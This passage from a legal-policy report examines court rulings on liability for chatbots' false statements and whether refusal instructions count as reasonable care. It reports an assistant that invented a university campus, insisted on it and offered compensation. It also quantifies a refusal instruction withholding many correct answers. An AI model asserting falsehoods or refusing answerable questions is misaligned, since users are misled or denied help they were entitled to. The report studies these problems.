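A Hamburg court reached a similar result for Grok, a general assistant on the social network X. According to the OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026), Grok had falsely claimed that an association received government money. In both cases, the injured party was the subject of the false statement, not a customer who relied on it.

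The Hangzhou Internet Court in China ruled for the developer of a general assistant. Zhejiang Fazhi Bao (2026) reports that on 29 June 2025 a user asked about applying to a university, and the assistant invented a campus. When the user objected, it insisted that the campus existed and offered 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong. The user sued for 9,999 yuan.

The judgment was not public when CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) appeared, so the court's reasoning is known from its own summary. The court held that an AI system can't make a legally binding promise and that this one had not conveyed any promise by the developer. The user therefore had to show that the developer was at fault. The court found no fault, because the developer had displayed prominent warnings and used the industry's standard methods to improve accuracy.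 It also found no actual harm because, according to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*, the false information had not affected the user's later decisions.

This decision may not protect a company that runs its own support chatbot. The court reasoned in part that a general assistant receives unpredictable questions on every subject, so its developer can't check every answer. An airline's chatbot mostly answers questions about the airline's own rules, which the airline knows and can check. A customer also has more reason to rely on an airline's account of its refund policy than on a general assistant's account of a university. Moffatt, unlike the user in Hangzhou, had spent money because of the answer.

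### Has a refusal instruction counted as reasonable care?

None of these decisions found that a company had taken reasonable care because it told its chatbot to decline when unsure. The decisions use different legal tests, so whether such an instruction matters could depend on the country.

In the Canadian case, the tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. The airline mainly argued that the right information was on another page, so the tribunal never had to decide whether testing or a cautious prompt would have been enough.

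The Hamm court's main reasoning ruled out such a defence. The court treated the false answers as the company's own misleading statements, for which it was liable regardless of the care it had taken. The court added that Aesthetify would have lost even if care had mattered, because it should have expected questions about its directors' qualifications and, as the later repair showed, could easily have prevented the false answers before launch. The court left open whether the same would apply if a user had provoked the error with a leading question.

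Of all the decisions, this one comes closest to requiring an instruction in the prompt, but the instruction concerned a particular topic and worked together with a filter. The repair also came too late to prevent an order against the company, because the court still saw a risk of repetition without a binding promise. After this ruling, a German company would find it hard to excuse leaving out a simple safeguard against an obvious question, but the safeguard might not protect it if the chatbot still gave a false answer.

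Chinese courts have given safeguards more weight. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, writes that AI providers have so far succeeded when they could show filtering, repeated warnings and technical safeguards such as retrieval. Liang doesn't list refusal instructions, though they might count as another safeguard. Liang also recommends keeping incident logs and dated versions of warnings. By the same logic, a company would do better to show test results for its refusal instruction than only to show that the prompt contained it.

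### What incident reports leave out

A false answer becomes a known incident only if someone notices it, keeps a record and pursues it. Moffatt had a screenshot and spent months writing to the airline. Cursor's customers were software developers who discussed the problem on Reddit and Hacker News, and Aesthetify faced a consumer association with the right to sue. Known incidents therefore leave out customers who accept a false refund rule and never discover the mistake.

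Prevented errors and needless refusals don't make the news either. Suppose a company receives a million questions a year, with the error rates from the worked example, and one false answer in 100,000 becomes a news story. Without the refusal instruction, the chatbot gives 150,000 false answers, and the company has a 78% chance of at least one story that year. With it, the chatbot gives 60,000 false answers, and the chance is 45%. A single story is therefore weak evidence of whether the company used the instruction. The instruction would also withhold 110,000 correct answers from customers, probably without producing any story.

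Some reports are also too thin to analyse. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a law journal article, cites a Reddit post from February 2026 about a British business whose AI chat assistant offered 80% off to a customer, who then placed an order worth more than £8,000. An unverified post can't show what the customer asked, what instructions the assistant had or whether a model was involved.

Incident databases can add their own mistakes. The OECD's *German Court Holds Doctors Liable for AI Chatbot's False Medical Claims* (2026) is labelled "AI generated" and names the doctors as the liable party, although the judgment was against their company. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039*, on Cursor, is more careful and describes the cancellations only as reported.

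Complaints to consumer bodies cover more ordinary cases. The China Consumers Association handled 985,928 complaints of all kinds in the first half of 2026. Common problems in those about AI customer service were unreliable information and difficulty reaching a person, according to CCPIT's *Consumer complaints related to AI customer service grow nationwide* (2026). Complaints can reveal some customers whom a chatbot failed to help, but they miss those who believed a false answer.

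A company can't set a confidence threshold from incidents alone. Suppose a correct automated answer saves an airline C$8 in staff time. If every false answer cost the airline C$812, as in Moffatt's case, an error would cost about 100 times what a correct answer saves, and the threshold would be 99%. If only one false answer in 50 led to such a payment, the average cost would be about C$16 and the threshold would fall to 67%. Both figures leave out the losses of customers who never claim, and nobody can tell from public incident reports how many such customers there are.
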